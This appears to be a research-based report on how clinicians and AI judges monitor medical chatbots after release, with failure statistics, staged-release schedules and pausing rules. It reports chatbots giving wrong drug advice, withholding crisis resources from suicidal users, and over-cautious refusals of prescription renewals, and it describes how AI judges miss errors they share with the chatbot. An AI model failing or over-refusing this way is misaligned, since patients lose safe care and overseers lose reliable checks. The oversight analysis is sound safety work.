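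The neurologists also read 100 conversations drawn at random from the 1,803 that the judge had rated good. Four contained critical errors, all about medicines. In one, jAImes recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease, which the neurologists considered inappropriate. In another, it mistook a common levodopa preparation for a different drug.

If the rate of four in 100 holds for all 1,803 conversations, about 72 of them contained a critical error, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 180. The neurologists had found five in the conversations the judge flagged. Lange and colleagues warn against adding the two counts to get an overall rate, but the comparison still shows that the judge missed far more critical errors than it helped the neurologists find.

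The errors counted as critical in the study range from a wrong drug name, which could lead a patient to take the wrong tablet, to an outdated description of a researcher's job, which would be unlikely to hurt anyone. Each neurologist also read a different half of the sample, so the result depends partly on how strict each one was.

Clinicians tested jAImes informally for about six months before launch, including by trying to make it break its rules, and found none of these failures. There was no formal safety validation. Nobody could help the suicidal users, because they used the chatbot anonymously and the judge ran only after the 129 days had ended. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that later monitoring cannot undo this.

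A pilot can also easily miss a type of emergency altogether. There were three suicidal conversations, and at that rate a pilot of 400 conversations would have only a 45% chance of including at least one.

### Two reports from the autumn of 2026

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of instructing the same model. Google's health app randomly assigned American adults to either a chatbot that led them step by step through preparing for a doctor's visit or one with minimal instructions. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design read 272 of the 866 conversations analyzed and rated each step for safety from 1 to 5.

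At least one step received a safety rating below 4 out of 5 in 12 of the 189 structured conversations (6.3%) and 3 of the 83 others (3.6%). Tan and colleagues conclude that the structured version was more useful without being less safe. The difference could be due to chance, but the groups were small, and the data are also compatible with the structured version getting low safety ratings about eight percentage points more often. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so it is not necessarily a failure.

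The clinicians read only completed conversations, although 42% of users had left before the end. Tan and colleagues note that people may have left because the chatbot repeated questions or ignored their concerns, in which case the ratings are too favourable.

Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians'. Similarly, in the Ash study, one of the three users who received no crisis resources left enthusiastic feedback, writing that the urge to self-harm had passed after the conversation. The chatbot may have helped that user, but it still broke a rule meant to protect other users, and the conversation would have counted as a success if judged by satisfaction ratings.

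The second report covers far more conversations but can't be compared with the others. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) draws on 352,649 conversations with a coaching chatbot that clients of the company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. An AI judge scored all of them and clinicians read a selection. The paper, written mostly by the company's staff, explains how to organise such oversight and isn't designed to estimate how often the chatbot fails.

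### Who was missing

Emergencies are the largest gap in these tests. The Boston clinic had screened them out, and none of AMIE's patients needed to be sent to emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues say AMIE's ability to handle emergencies in practice hasn't been studied. The Oxford trial did include emergencies, but its volunteers weren't ill.

AMIE's patients also had to speak English as their main language and own a computer, because supervision didn't work on a phone. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. Google's study required English and an Android phone, and excluded people who were pregnant or had a known mental health disorder or sexually transmitted infection. Both studies enrolled only adults. The people they excluded might well use a hospital's chatbot if it were open to them.

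Such exclusions don't keep people from raising the excluded subjects. Two of the 114 patients who started a conversation with AMIE wanted to talk about a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although they had booked their appointment for something else. Google's researchers removed 53 conversations, about 6% of those that had passed the other checks, because the participants were ineligible. Removing them is correct practice for a study with fixed entry criteria, but they would have been among the most useful conversations for a hospital to read before opening a chatbot to everyone.

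### The pilots side by side

The upper bounds below are one-sided 95% bounds calculated from the published counts.

| Chatbot and setting | Conversations | Reviewed by clinicians | What counts as a failure here | Failures found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, Boston primary care (Brodeur and colleagues) | 100 | All, live | Physician stops the conversation | 0 | 3% |
| AMIE, same conversations | 100 | All, live | Physician adds or corrects something | 3 (up to 6 of 98 in later reports) | 7.6% (12%) |
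| Ash, mental health app (Stamatis and colleagues) | 20,000 | Random 600, plus 344 flagged | User at risk gets no crisis resources | 0 in the random 600, 3 among those flagged | 0.5% of all conversations, 39% of those with risk |
| jAImes, public Parkinson's service (Lange and colleagues) | 2,035 | Random 100 of those rated good, plus 224 flagged | Clinically critical error | 4 in the random 100, 5 among those flagged | 8.9% of those rated good |
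| Structured visit preparation, Google app (Tan and colleagues) | 725 | 189 completed ones | Any step rated 3 or lower for safety | 12 | 10% of completed ones |
| Included Health's assistant (Included Health) | Not stated | All clinical ones | Guardrail misses a high-risk case | 1.7% | Needs the number of cases |
| PatientGPT, Hartford | 400 | All | Not published | None apparent | 0.75% |

The tests that found zero failures used the narrowest definitions of failure. They counted conversations that a physician had to stop, which few problems are serious enough to require, or failures to give crisis resources, which can only affect users at risk. When clinicians judged two chatbots' medical content, they found problems in about 4% to 6% of the conversations they sampled, even though both chatbots had instructions not to diagnose or recommend treatment.

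If PatientGPT made critical errors as often as jAImes did in its apparently good conversations, its 400 pilot conversations should have contained about 16 critical errors. Either PatientGPT is much more accurate, which is possible because it is a different system and has access to medical records, or its reviewers were looking for a narrower set of problems than the German neurologists were. Hartford could show which is true by publishing the criteria its clinicians used.

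## How failures are caught during a pilot and after release

A hospital can catch a chatbot's failure while the patient is still typing, when someone reads the conversation afterwards, or when the patient turns up in an emergency department. Early detection is better for that patient, but later evidence can reveal failures that no one could have noticed by reading the conversation.

| Channel | What it can catch | What it misses | When |
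|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician watching live | Dangerous advice, in time to correct it | Anything the patient doesn't write | Within minutes |
| Clinician reading every transcript | The same errors, usually after the patient has seen the advice | Unmentioned symptoms and what the patient did next | Hours to days |
| Clinician reading a random sample | Common errors, with a fair estimate of their frequency | Most rare failures | Often months for a rare failure |
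| AI judge | Errors that match its instructions, in any conversation | Errors it shares with the chatbot | Seconds to days |
| Patient reports | Confusing or obviously wrong advice | Bad advice that the patient believed | Days to weeks |
| Link to later care and deaths | Harm, even after a transcript that looks fine | Failures that hurt nobody, and care at other hospitals | Days to months |

### Watching, reading and listening to patients

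A clinician who watches live can correct bad advice before the patient acts on it. AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026) covers a talk by Jared Joselowitz of Ufonia, whose voice agent Dora had made about 200,000 clinical calls to British patients. He warned that by the time a dashboard shows a problem, the harm may already have happened.

Live supervision is too expensive for wide use. If a hospital has 1,000 ten-minute conversations a day, watching them all takes about 21 clinicians working eight-hour shifts. Reading every transcript is faster. When clinicians find a failure, they can phone the patient and search earlier conversations for the same mistake.

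Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) write in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm in ordinary care, but that patients can't easily report problems with clinical AI because most of it is invisible to them. Patients can see a chatbot, but they often can't tell that its advice was wrong. If 85 conversations in 100,000 contain a failure, a third of those harm the patient and one harmed patient in ten complains, the hospital will receive about three complaints.

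Joyce and colleagues recommend recording near misses, which are more common than actual harm, and giving users a simple way to report problems, such as a thumbs-down button. They also suggest adding an AI flag to the hospital's existing incident reports. The sister who drove the young woman with ketoacidosis to hospital could report a near miss, and the emergency doctor who treated her could use the flag, but only if someone asks whether the patient had consulted the chatbot.

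### When the transcript looks safe

If the young woman never mentions her diabetes and the chatbot misses it in her record, its advice to drink fluids and rest will look fine to a clinician or an AI judge. The first sign that the advice was wrong for her is her admission to intensive care the next day.

The hospital therefore has to look at what happened after the conversation. It can search its records for emergency visits, admissions and deaths within, say, seven days of advice to stay at home, and ask clinicians to compare each one with the transcript. In a pilot of 400 conversations, a nurse could phone every patient after a week. Patients who don't answer need a further check, since some may be in hospital.

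Bad advice is hard to detect from the total number of later emergency department visits. Suppose 10,000 conversations a month end with advice to stay at home, and 1% of those patients go to an emergency department within a week for reasons unrelated to any error. That is about 100 visits, and the total would often vary by ten in either direction by chance. Three extra visits caused by bad advice would be too few to notice in the total, but clinicians could still find them by reading about 103 charts instead of 10,000 transcripts.

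The search also misses anyone who goes to a different hospital, unless the one doing the search can obtain insurance claims or regional records. None of these records show failures that did no harm. Follow-up can therefore show that a transcript was misleading, but an uneventful week doesn't prove that the advice was right.

Few published audits include what later happened to users. Stamatis and colleagues reviewed only Ash's transcripts, so a user who hid all signs of risk and then self-harmed would count as safe. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report an adverse health outcome if it "becomes aware" of one, but that clause doesn't require it to look for them.

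### What 20 random reviews a day can find

If 1% of conversations were high-risk and PatientGPT failed in those at its red-team rate, there would be 85 failures per 100,000 conversations. Clinicians who read 20 random conversations a day, as Hartford planned, would wait 59 days on average to see a failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read about 3,520 conversations, which would take 176 days. If they recognised only 70% of the failures they read, they would need 252 days for the same chance of catching one.

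The 176-day wait is the same however busy the chatbot is, so failures affect more patients when it is busier. About 150 failures would occur in that time at 1,000 conversations a day, and about 750 at 5,000 a day.

Clinicians can shorten the wait by reading more of the conversations in which a failure is likely. The table assumes that failures again occur at a rate of 85 per 100,000 and that reviewers notice all of them. The shares in the first column are illustrative, except for one third, which is the share of symptom conversations in Hartford's early testing.

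| Conversations that clinicians sample | Failure rate among them | Conversations for a 95% chance of one failure | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.085% | 3,523 | 176 |
| The third that mention symptoms, if they contain all the failures | 0.255% | 1,174 | 59 |
| The 5% that mention a warning sign such as chest pain or vomiting, if they contain 80% of the failures | 1.36% | 219 | 11 |
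| The high-risk 1%, if someone could identify them all | 8.5% | 34 | 2 |

The last row can't be achieved in practice, because many failures happen when a dangerous case looks harmless. A simple search for words like "vomiting" is realistic and, though crude, cuts the wait from six months to under two weeks.

A hospital should still review some conversations at random. If the young woman asks only whether insulin causes nausea, a search for warning signs may miss her message. If 15 of the 20 reviews are targeted and five are random, the wait in the third row rises only to 15 days, and the random reviews provide at least a slow check on what the search misses. The hospital also has to reweight the results, because a report based only on conversations with warning signs would make the chatbot look 16 times worse than it is.

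### How many of an AI judge's flags are real

An AI judge can review every conversation, but most of its flags are false when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of safe conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it catches 68 of the 85 failures and raises 4,996 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its 5,064 flags are correct.

This is still 16 times the yield of random reading. Clinicians who read 20 flags a day would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within about 11 days. But 1,000 conversations a day would produce about 51 flags, so they couldn't keep up. They would also read 73 false alarms for every real failure, and people tend to skim when nearly every flag is a false alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such judges, notes that studies of past conversations may not capture this alert fatigue.

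Cutting the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of flags that are real failures from 1.3% to 6.4%. Raising its sensitivity to 100% instead would lift that share only to 1.7%, though it would also catch the 17 failures the judge missed.

The Ash study provides the clearest measurement on live health conversations. In the random sample of 600, the judge correctly flagged all six users at risk and wrongly flagged five others. But it only had to recognise a user at risk, which is easier than recognising a mistake by the chatbot. In the larger audit, only 0.9% of the flagged conversations that clinicians read contained a failure.

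In September, a flag in any of the judge's four runs sent a conversation to clinicians unless Ash's classifier had already caught it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so for December Stamatis and colleagues required flags in at least three runs. The stricter rule would have cut September's flags from 576 to 258. It looks safe on their evidence, since all three known failures had at least three flags and none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags was a failure. But a hospital that raises its threshold because staff time is limited may not have a month of reviewed conversations to check the new threshold against.

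The judge for the Parkinson's chatbot jAImes did much worse at finding medical errors, passing an estimated 72 conversations that contained critical errors. The two studies used different judges and definitions, but the contrast suggests that a judge that reliably detects users in crisis can still be poor at finding medical errors.

Results from tests outside live use also vary widely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), AI judges caught between 77% and 85% of the simulated conversations in which clinicians saw a high potential for harm. The judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* caught every unsafe answer in a set of 120, but it flagged 44% of the answers while clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe, so about 15% of its flags were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 85 in 100,000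 conversations contained a failure, about one flag in 470 would be correct. A hospital therefore can't assume that the share of correct flags in a published test will hold for its own patients.

### Blind spots shared with the chatbot

An AI judge built on the same model as the chatbot may make the same factual errors. If the model has learned incorrectly that a drug is suitable for a condition, the chatbot will recommend it and the judge will approve the recommendation. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of how judges and clinicians assess medical chatbots, cites earlier research showing that AI judges tend to favour their own answers.

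The suicide-risk study shows why this is hard to measure. GPT-4o, acting as judge, agreed most closely with clinicians about conversations in which GPT-4o had also been the chatbot (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least about those with Gemini 3 (0.71). The clinicians also agreed most with one another about the GPT-4o conversations, so the judge's higher score there may mean that those conversations were easier to judge, not that GPT-4o is better at judging its own.

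A judge that makes some of the same factual errors as the chatbot can look better in validation than it is. Suppose it catches 95% of ordinary failures but only 20% of those caused by shared errors. If the two kinds are equally common, it catches 57.5% overall. But clinicians who test the judge by planting mistakes might plant only the ordinary kind and measure a catch rate of 95%.

Using a different company's model as the judge should reduce the false beliefs it shares with the chatbot, although models trained on similar text may still share some. The judge would still lack facts missing from the transcript, so giving it the patient's medical record would help. The record would include the young woman's diabetes even if the chatbot had overlooked it. To find the remaining shared errors, clinicians have to read conversations that the judge passed and check what happened to the patients.

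### Utah's staged releases

In a staged release, review becomes lighter as evidence accumulates. Utah has written schedules for this because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. Its pilots concern prescriptions rather than general medical advice, but a hospital releasing a chatbot must also decide how many cases to check before reducing review.

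Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026. The company's app analyses photos of the patient's face, asks about medical history and prescribes topical treatments such as creams for mild to moderate acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Sunil gives these thresholds in prescriptions instead of patients, which would make the stages shorter if patients come back.

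The upper bound on the failure rate is 3% after 100 cases without a failure and 0.6% after 500. An AI that wrote one bad prescription in 200 would have a 61% chance of completing the first stage without one, and an 8% chance of completing both stages without one. For an AI that wrote one in 1,000, the chances would be 90% and 61%.

These numbers are defensible for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause a rash or do nothing. They provide weaker evidence about unusual patients. If one patient in 50 has a reason to avoid a particular cream, 500 patients would include about ten such cases, and if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%. The same schedule would be far too short for a chatbot that advises people with chest pain. If 1% of its conversations were high-risk, 500 would include only five, and the upper bound for those would be 45% even with no failures.

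The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. If the true failure rate were 0.6%, a physician reading 20 cases a week would need 25 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) lasts 12 months from launch. All parties must sign any amendment to the safety protocol, so none can change the schedule without the others' agreement.

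Doctronic's schedule is longer. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after it is made, and then they review 5% to 10% a month. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after the second. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample. If that is right, physicians would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases, and the bound from the second stage alone would be 3% instead of 0.3%.

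### Rules for moving on and for pausing

If review becomes lighter after a set number of cases, a bad system can reach the lighter stage as quickly as a good one. The agreement with Doctronic lists benchmarks for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set required values. A third Utah company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, does have numerical limits. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's comparison of the two pilots.

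That allows at most four disagreements in 250 in the first stage and nine in 1,000 in the second. At those counts, the upper bounds on the true disagreement rate are 3.6% and 1.6%. The true rate could therefore be higher than the limit suggests, but the limit can still stop an inaccurate system.

Doctronic's early results show how much such a limit depends on how agreement is counted. In the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two physicians had agreed with 97% of the renewals. Neither figure would meet Legion's first limit. Many of the disputes were requests for more information, not necessarily AI errors. But reviewing only the disputed cases again can only raise the agreement rate, so a fair check would also give the second physician some cases that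 the first had approved.

The physicians in those figures worked for Doctronic, and the company graded the disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The state has since begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the department of any serious safety incident.

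In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. Either the state or the company can end it at any time, but without a numerical limit, the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the results justified a pause.

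A pausing rule has to allow for repeated checks. If a hospital tests each batch of conversations separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the risk of at least one false alarm over ten batches is 40%. Statisticians avoid this with sequential tests, which keep a running score across all the data. Suppose a failure rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable and one in 200 is not. The score starts at 1 and changes with each conversation:

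- after a failure, multiply it by 0.005/0.001, which is 5;
- after a conversation without one, multiply it by 0.995/0.999, which is about 0.996.

It takes about 400 conversations without a failure to offset the effect of one failure on the score. The hospital pauses the chatbot if the score reaches 20 and moves to lighter review if it falls to 1/20. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks it.

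| Failures so far | Pause if they all occur within the first | Otherwise, lighter review after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 747 conversations |
| 1 | – | 1,149 conversations |
| 2 | 57 conversations | 1,551 conversations |
| 3 | 459 conversations | 1,954 conversations |

The rule depends on the two rates, so clinicians should choose them before the pilot and set stricter ones for more severe failures. After one of the most severe failures, such as telling a patient with ketoacidosis to stay at home, the hospital should pause the chatbot's symptom advice without waiting for a score and keep it paused until it knows why this happened. It can still book appointments through the chatbot. A conversation should count as clean only after its follow-up period has ended, because the patient may still go to an emergency department before then.

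Someone must have the authority to apply the rule. Joyce and colleagues want each hospital to prepare a plan for pausing or withdrawing an AI tool and, where possible, to keep the people who oversee the tool separate from those who deploy it. This separation matters because a team that has spent a year launching a chatbot is badly placed to judge whether two failures in 57 conversations were due to chance.

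### After a model update

A sequential score describes one version of the chatbot, and even a small update can remove old failures and add new ones. AI Engineer cites research on Llama 2, now an old model, in which changing only the prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less fragile, but a hospital can't assume that a small edit is harmless.

When a hospital restarts the count after an update, it can still use the old version's record by giving those conversations less weight, as with red-team scenarios. Suppose the old version had 3,000 conversations without a failure and the new version has had 100. The 100 new conversations alone give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. If each old conversation counts as a tenth of a new one, the hospital has the equivalent of 400 new conversations, and the bound falls to 0.75%.

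To choose that weight, it can send the opening messages of past conversations to both versions and have clinicians read the cases where the advice differs. If only three of 1,000 replies differ in urgency, most of the old record probably still applies. The comparison works less well for later messages, because the patient was responding to what the old version had said.

Doctronic's pilot shows how changing an AI system can make its earlier results less informative. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious, and the company said it could tune the system to approve more. The extra approvals would come from cases that the AI had previously sent to a doctor, so the 91% agreement on its earlier approvals is weak evidence about them. All of these new approvals need review, even if the pilot has moved to reviewing only a sample of the others.

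Ufonia tests every changed prompt in simulated conversations before using it with patients, and records which version handled each call. Hospitals that buy a chatbot need the same record from the supplier, because without it they may not know when the version has changed and their counts should restart. The AI judge also needs to be rechecked when its own model is updated. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends version tracking and periodic revalidation of judges, since a sudden drop in flags could mean either that the chatbot has improved or that the judge is missing more of the chatbot's mistakes.

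## What evidence should be enough to release the chatbot widely

A chatbot that sometimes fails can still be worth releasing if patients are better off with it than without it. To judge that, a hospital must know what its patients do now when they feel ill in the evening. Some phone a nurse line, some ask ChatGPT or search the web, and some wait until morning. Others go straight to an emergency department, and for them the main effect of a chatbot is that it might tell them to stay at home.

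The table is an illustration based on assumed rates of underestimating the urgency of a high-risk problem. The rates are 30% for people who decide alone or with a general chatbot, 10% each for a nurse line and the hospital's chatbot, and zero for people who go straight to an emergency department.

| What 100 high-risk patients would otherwise do | Under-triage without the chatbot | Under-triage with it |
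|---|---|---|
| 80 decide alone or ask a general chatbot, 20 phone a nurse | 26 | 10 |
| 20 decide alone or ask a general chatbot, 80 phone a nurse | 14 | 10 |
| 10 decide alone or ask a general chatbot, 30 phone a nurse, 60 go straight to an emergency department | 6 | 10 |

The same chatbot prevents 16 errors in the first group and adds four in the third. A hospital can roughly estimate which row applies to it by asking pilot users, before the conversation starts, what they would do without the chatbot.

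### How often the alternatives go wrong

Telephone triage is the best-studied alternative. Callers to England's NHS 111 line first speak to a call handler without medical training, who follows a computer script. About half then get a call back from a clinician, usually a nurse. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) took 98,946 calls from 2019 and 2020 that had gone through both steps and linked them to hospital records for the next 24 hours. It counted a call as potential under-triage if the clinician had decided the patient could wait more than six hours, but a hospital then admitted the patient or emergency staff rated the case as very urgent or worse.

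That happened in 1.7% of calls. But among the 3,003 patients whom emergency staff rated as very urgent or worse, the clinicians had under-triaged 16.4%. A chatbot's rate of missed emergencies should be compared with the 16.4%, because both are percentages of urgent cases rather than of all calls. If a chatbot missed 5% of emergencies, its rate would be about a third of the clinicians' 16.4%, but comparing it with the 1.7% would make it look three times worse than them.

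The untrained call handlers had under-triaged only about 5% of the same 3,003 patients, because they rated most callers as urgent. The data also include only calls that they had passed on for urgent care, which makes their performance look better than it was. Even without the most extreme 5% of clinicians, the odds of potential under-triage varied between clinicians about eightfold on one definition and sixteenfold on the other. "As safe as a nurse" is therefore a vague standard unless the hospital measures the performance of its own nurse line.

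Human triage also looks worse on harder cases. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review in which out-of-hours telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with high urgency and 46% in high-risk groups. PatientGPT's red-team failure rate of 8.5% can't be compared fairly with these results, because the nurses and the chatbot faced different cases. It would look worse than human triage of all patients (3% unsafe), but better than triage of high-urgency patients (11%) and much better than triage in high-risk groups (54%).

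Studies differ as much in what they count as an error as in the cases they cover. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore*, counted later hospital admissions, which include patients who got worse only after a correct answer. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, assessors rated the calls and counted only errors they considered clinically relevant. *Factors associated with undertriage in patients* cites published undertriage rates from 0.04% to 10% for telephone triage and reports that they are hard to compare because definitions and protocols differ.

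The evidence on symptom checkers has the same problem. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies with real patients, none of which tested generative AI. One Finnish tool under-triaged patients in 17.2% of 877 assessments, but its "safe triage" rate was 97.6% because the researchers classed most of the under-triage as safe.

The best figures on patients who decide alone come from written cases. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies. On average, laypeople recognised 68% of emergencies, language models 67% and symptom checkers 75%. The language models were no newer than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so their figure is out of date, but the figure for laypeople probably isn't.

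| Alternative | What counted as an error | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians after NHS 111 (Sexton and colleagues) | Told to wait over six hours, then admitted or rated very urgent | All calls | 1.7% |
| The same clinicians | Told to wait over six hours | Patients rated very urgent or worse | 16.4% |
| Nurse-led helpline (Wang and colleagues) | Not sent to hospital, but admitted through an emergency department within 72 hours | 2,232 calls | 4.9% |
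| Nurses, out of hours (*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*) | Clinically relevant under-triage | Assessed calls | 3.7% |
| General practitioners, same study | Clinically relevant under-triage | Assessed calls | 7.3% |
| Symptom checkers with real patients (*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*) | Varies by study | Users assessed | 2% to 17.2% |
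| Laypeople alone (Kopka and colleagues) | Emergency not recognised | Written emergencies | 32% |

The fairest comparison gives the same cases to the tool and to nurses, but the result still depends on which cases are chosen. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases that had been reported to regulators because the original triage was wrong. The symptom checker got 91% right, which shows that software can catch some human errors. But the human score on such a set is zero by design, so a hospital would also need to test the tool on cases that its nurses got right.

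### The case for releasing it and monitoring

Delaying release also harms patients. If a hospital in the first row of the opening table has 100 high-risk conversations a month, a year's delay means 192 more cases of under-triage. Nobody will trace these to the hospital, because they happen at home or in a conversation with ChatGPT. With the hospital's chatbot, clinicians at least read some of the conversations, and patients can book care directly.

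Chatbots also tend to change faster than researchers can complete trials. The models in the Oxford trial came out in the spring of 2024, nearly two years before its results appeared. A hospital that insists on a finished trial may get a reliable answer about a chatbot that its supplier has already replaced. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools or put off investors. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but its concern about delay is still valid.

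The weak point is the assumption that the hospital's chatbot fails less often than what patients use now. This assumption is plausible for patients who would otherwise decide alone, but Hartford's two tests of PatientGPT didn't examine it.

### The case for trials first

Girish Nadkarni proposes testing a chatbot like a new drug, with safety tests first, then efficacy tests, then randomised trials. The best reason to do this is that a hospital's name can change what patients do with the advice. Suppose half of patients follow ChatGPT when it wrongly tells them to wait, but 80% follow their own hospital's chatbot when it makes the same mistake. The hospital's chatbot then has to make that mistake no more than five-eighths as often as ChatGPT to avoid causing more harm. A red team can't measure this effect because it scores the chatbot's answers, not what patients do with them.

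A trial can also detect harm that nobody thought to define as a failure. Patients might stop phoning their doctor about symptoms they would once have mentioned, or anxious patients might visit the emergency department more often, even if every chatbot transcript looks fine. Once every patient has access, there is no comparison group for measuring these changes.

A trial can test the whole service, including the monitoring and the route to care, while the supplier updates the model under agreed rules. The result would then depend less on one version of the model, which partly answers the objection about outdated models.

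### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about what the chatbot should be compared with. People who favour release tend to picture a patient who would otherwise use ChatGPT alone at night, while people who want trials first tend to picture one who would otherwise phone a nurse. Both kinds of patient exist, and a survey of pilot users would show how common each is.

They also disagree about who should bear the risk. The patient suffers the injury, while the hospital and the developer gain from the bookings. Palmer reports that Hartford next planned a version of PatientGPT that would let new patients join its primary care service, which increases the commercial reward. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the makers of these devices to be responsible for their safety and performance,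 arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That is reasonable for a fault in the model. It is less convincing when the hospital chose how many conversations to review, and Hartford also owns part of the developer.

The third disagreement is about whether monitoring works fast enough. At 20 random reviews a day, it could take about six months to detect a failure that affects 85 in 100,000 conversations. Monitoring is therefore a good substitute for advance evidence on common, minor failures, such as sending too many people to urgent care, but a bad one for rare, deadly failures. A hospital can demand strong evidence before release for the most severe class of failures and learn about the rest through monitoring after release.

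### Setting the pass mark before the test

An acceptance rule states in advance what result would justify release. Without one, a hospital that wants to launch can judge almost any result good enough. Joyce and colleagues recommend defining safety metrics and thresholds before deployment, along with a fallback workflow for when the tool is offline.

Such a rule might look like this. The limits are illustrative, and the samples give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit.

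| Worst likely result of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | 1% of conversations with such an emergency | No failures in 299, or at most one in 473 |
| Temporary injury | 5% of conversations about such a problem | No failures in 59, or at most one in 93 |
| Unnecessary visit | 20% of conversations about minor symptoms | At most 30 failures in 200 |

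Clinicians can choose the first limit by working out how many patients would be harmed at that failure rate. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year and 1% are such emergencies, a 1% failure rate means ten failures in 1,000 emergencies. If a third of those failures cause serious harm, about three patients a year are seriously hurt. The governance board has to decide whether it can defend that number, given how many of the same 1,000 patients would have been harmed without the chatbot.

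The second option in each of the first two rows requires more test cases but is more likely to pass a good chatbot. A chatbot that fails in 0.2% of emergencies has a 55% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 299 cases, and a 76% chance of passing one that allows at most one in 473. The hospital must choose the option before testing starts, because a team that sees one failure in 299 cases and then extends the test has a higher chance of passing an unsafe chatbot than the 5% it reports.

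Since an ordinary pilot would include too few emergencies, most of the evidence for the first row has to come from simulated patients and from pilots that recruit people at higher risk. The simulated cases should resemble the emergencies that the hospital's patients have, or even a chatbot that is safer than the nurse line may fail the test.

The rule should also name the conditions for pausing the chatbot's symptom advice after release. Besides a severe failure with a real patient, these could be:

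- the supplier has changed the language model or the triage instructions, and the new version hasn't passed the same tests;
- clinicians are more than a day behind in reading flagged conversations;
- the hospital can't establish what happened to more than a tenth of the patients whom the chatbot told to stay at home.

These three matter even if the chatbot has made no mistake, because a hospital that relies on monitoring to justify releasing a chatbot loses that justification when the monitoring stops working.

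### How large a comparative trial has to be

Passing such a rule shows that failures are below a limit, but not that the chatbot is better than the alternative. That takes a direct comparison. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% requires about 23,500 conversations in each arm, which would produce about 24 failures in one arm and 47 in the other.

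A health system with tens of thousands of users could collect 47,000 conversations, but reading them all would be harder. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,900 hours, or more than two clinicians working full time for a year. If the health system used an AI judge instead, the judge's errors could easily hide a difference of one in 1,000.

A trial limited to high-risk conversations needs far fewer conversations. It needs about 515 in each arm to show that a new chatbot has halved a failure rate of 8.5%. To find that many, researchers would have to screen 51,500 conversations per arm if 1% are high-risk, but only 5,150 if they recruit patients for whom 10% of conversations are high-risk.

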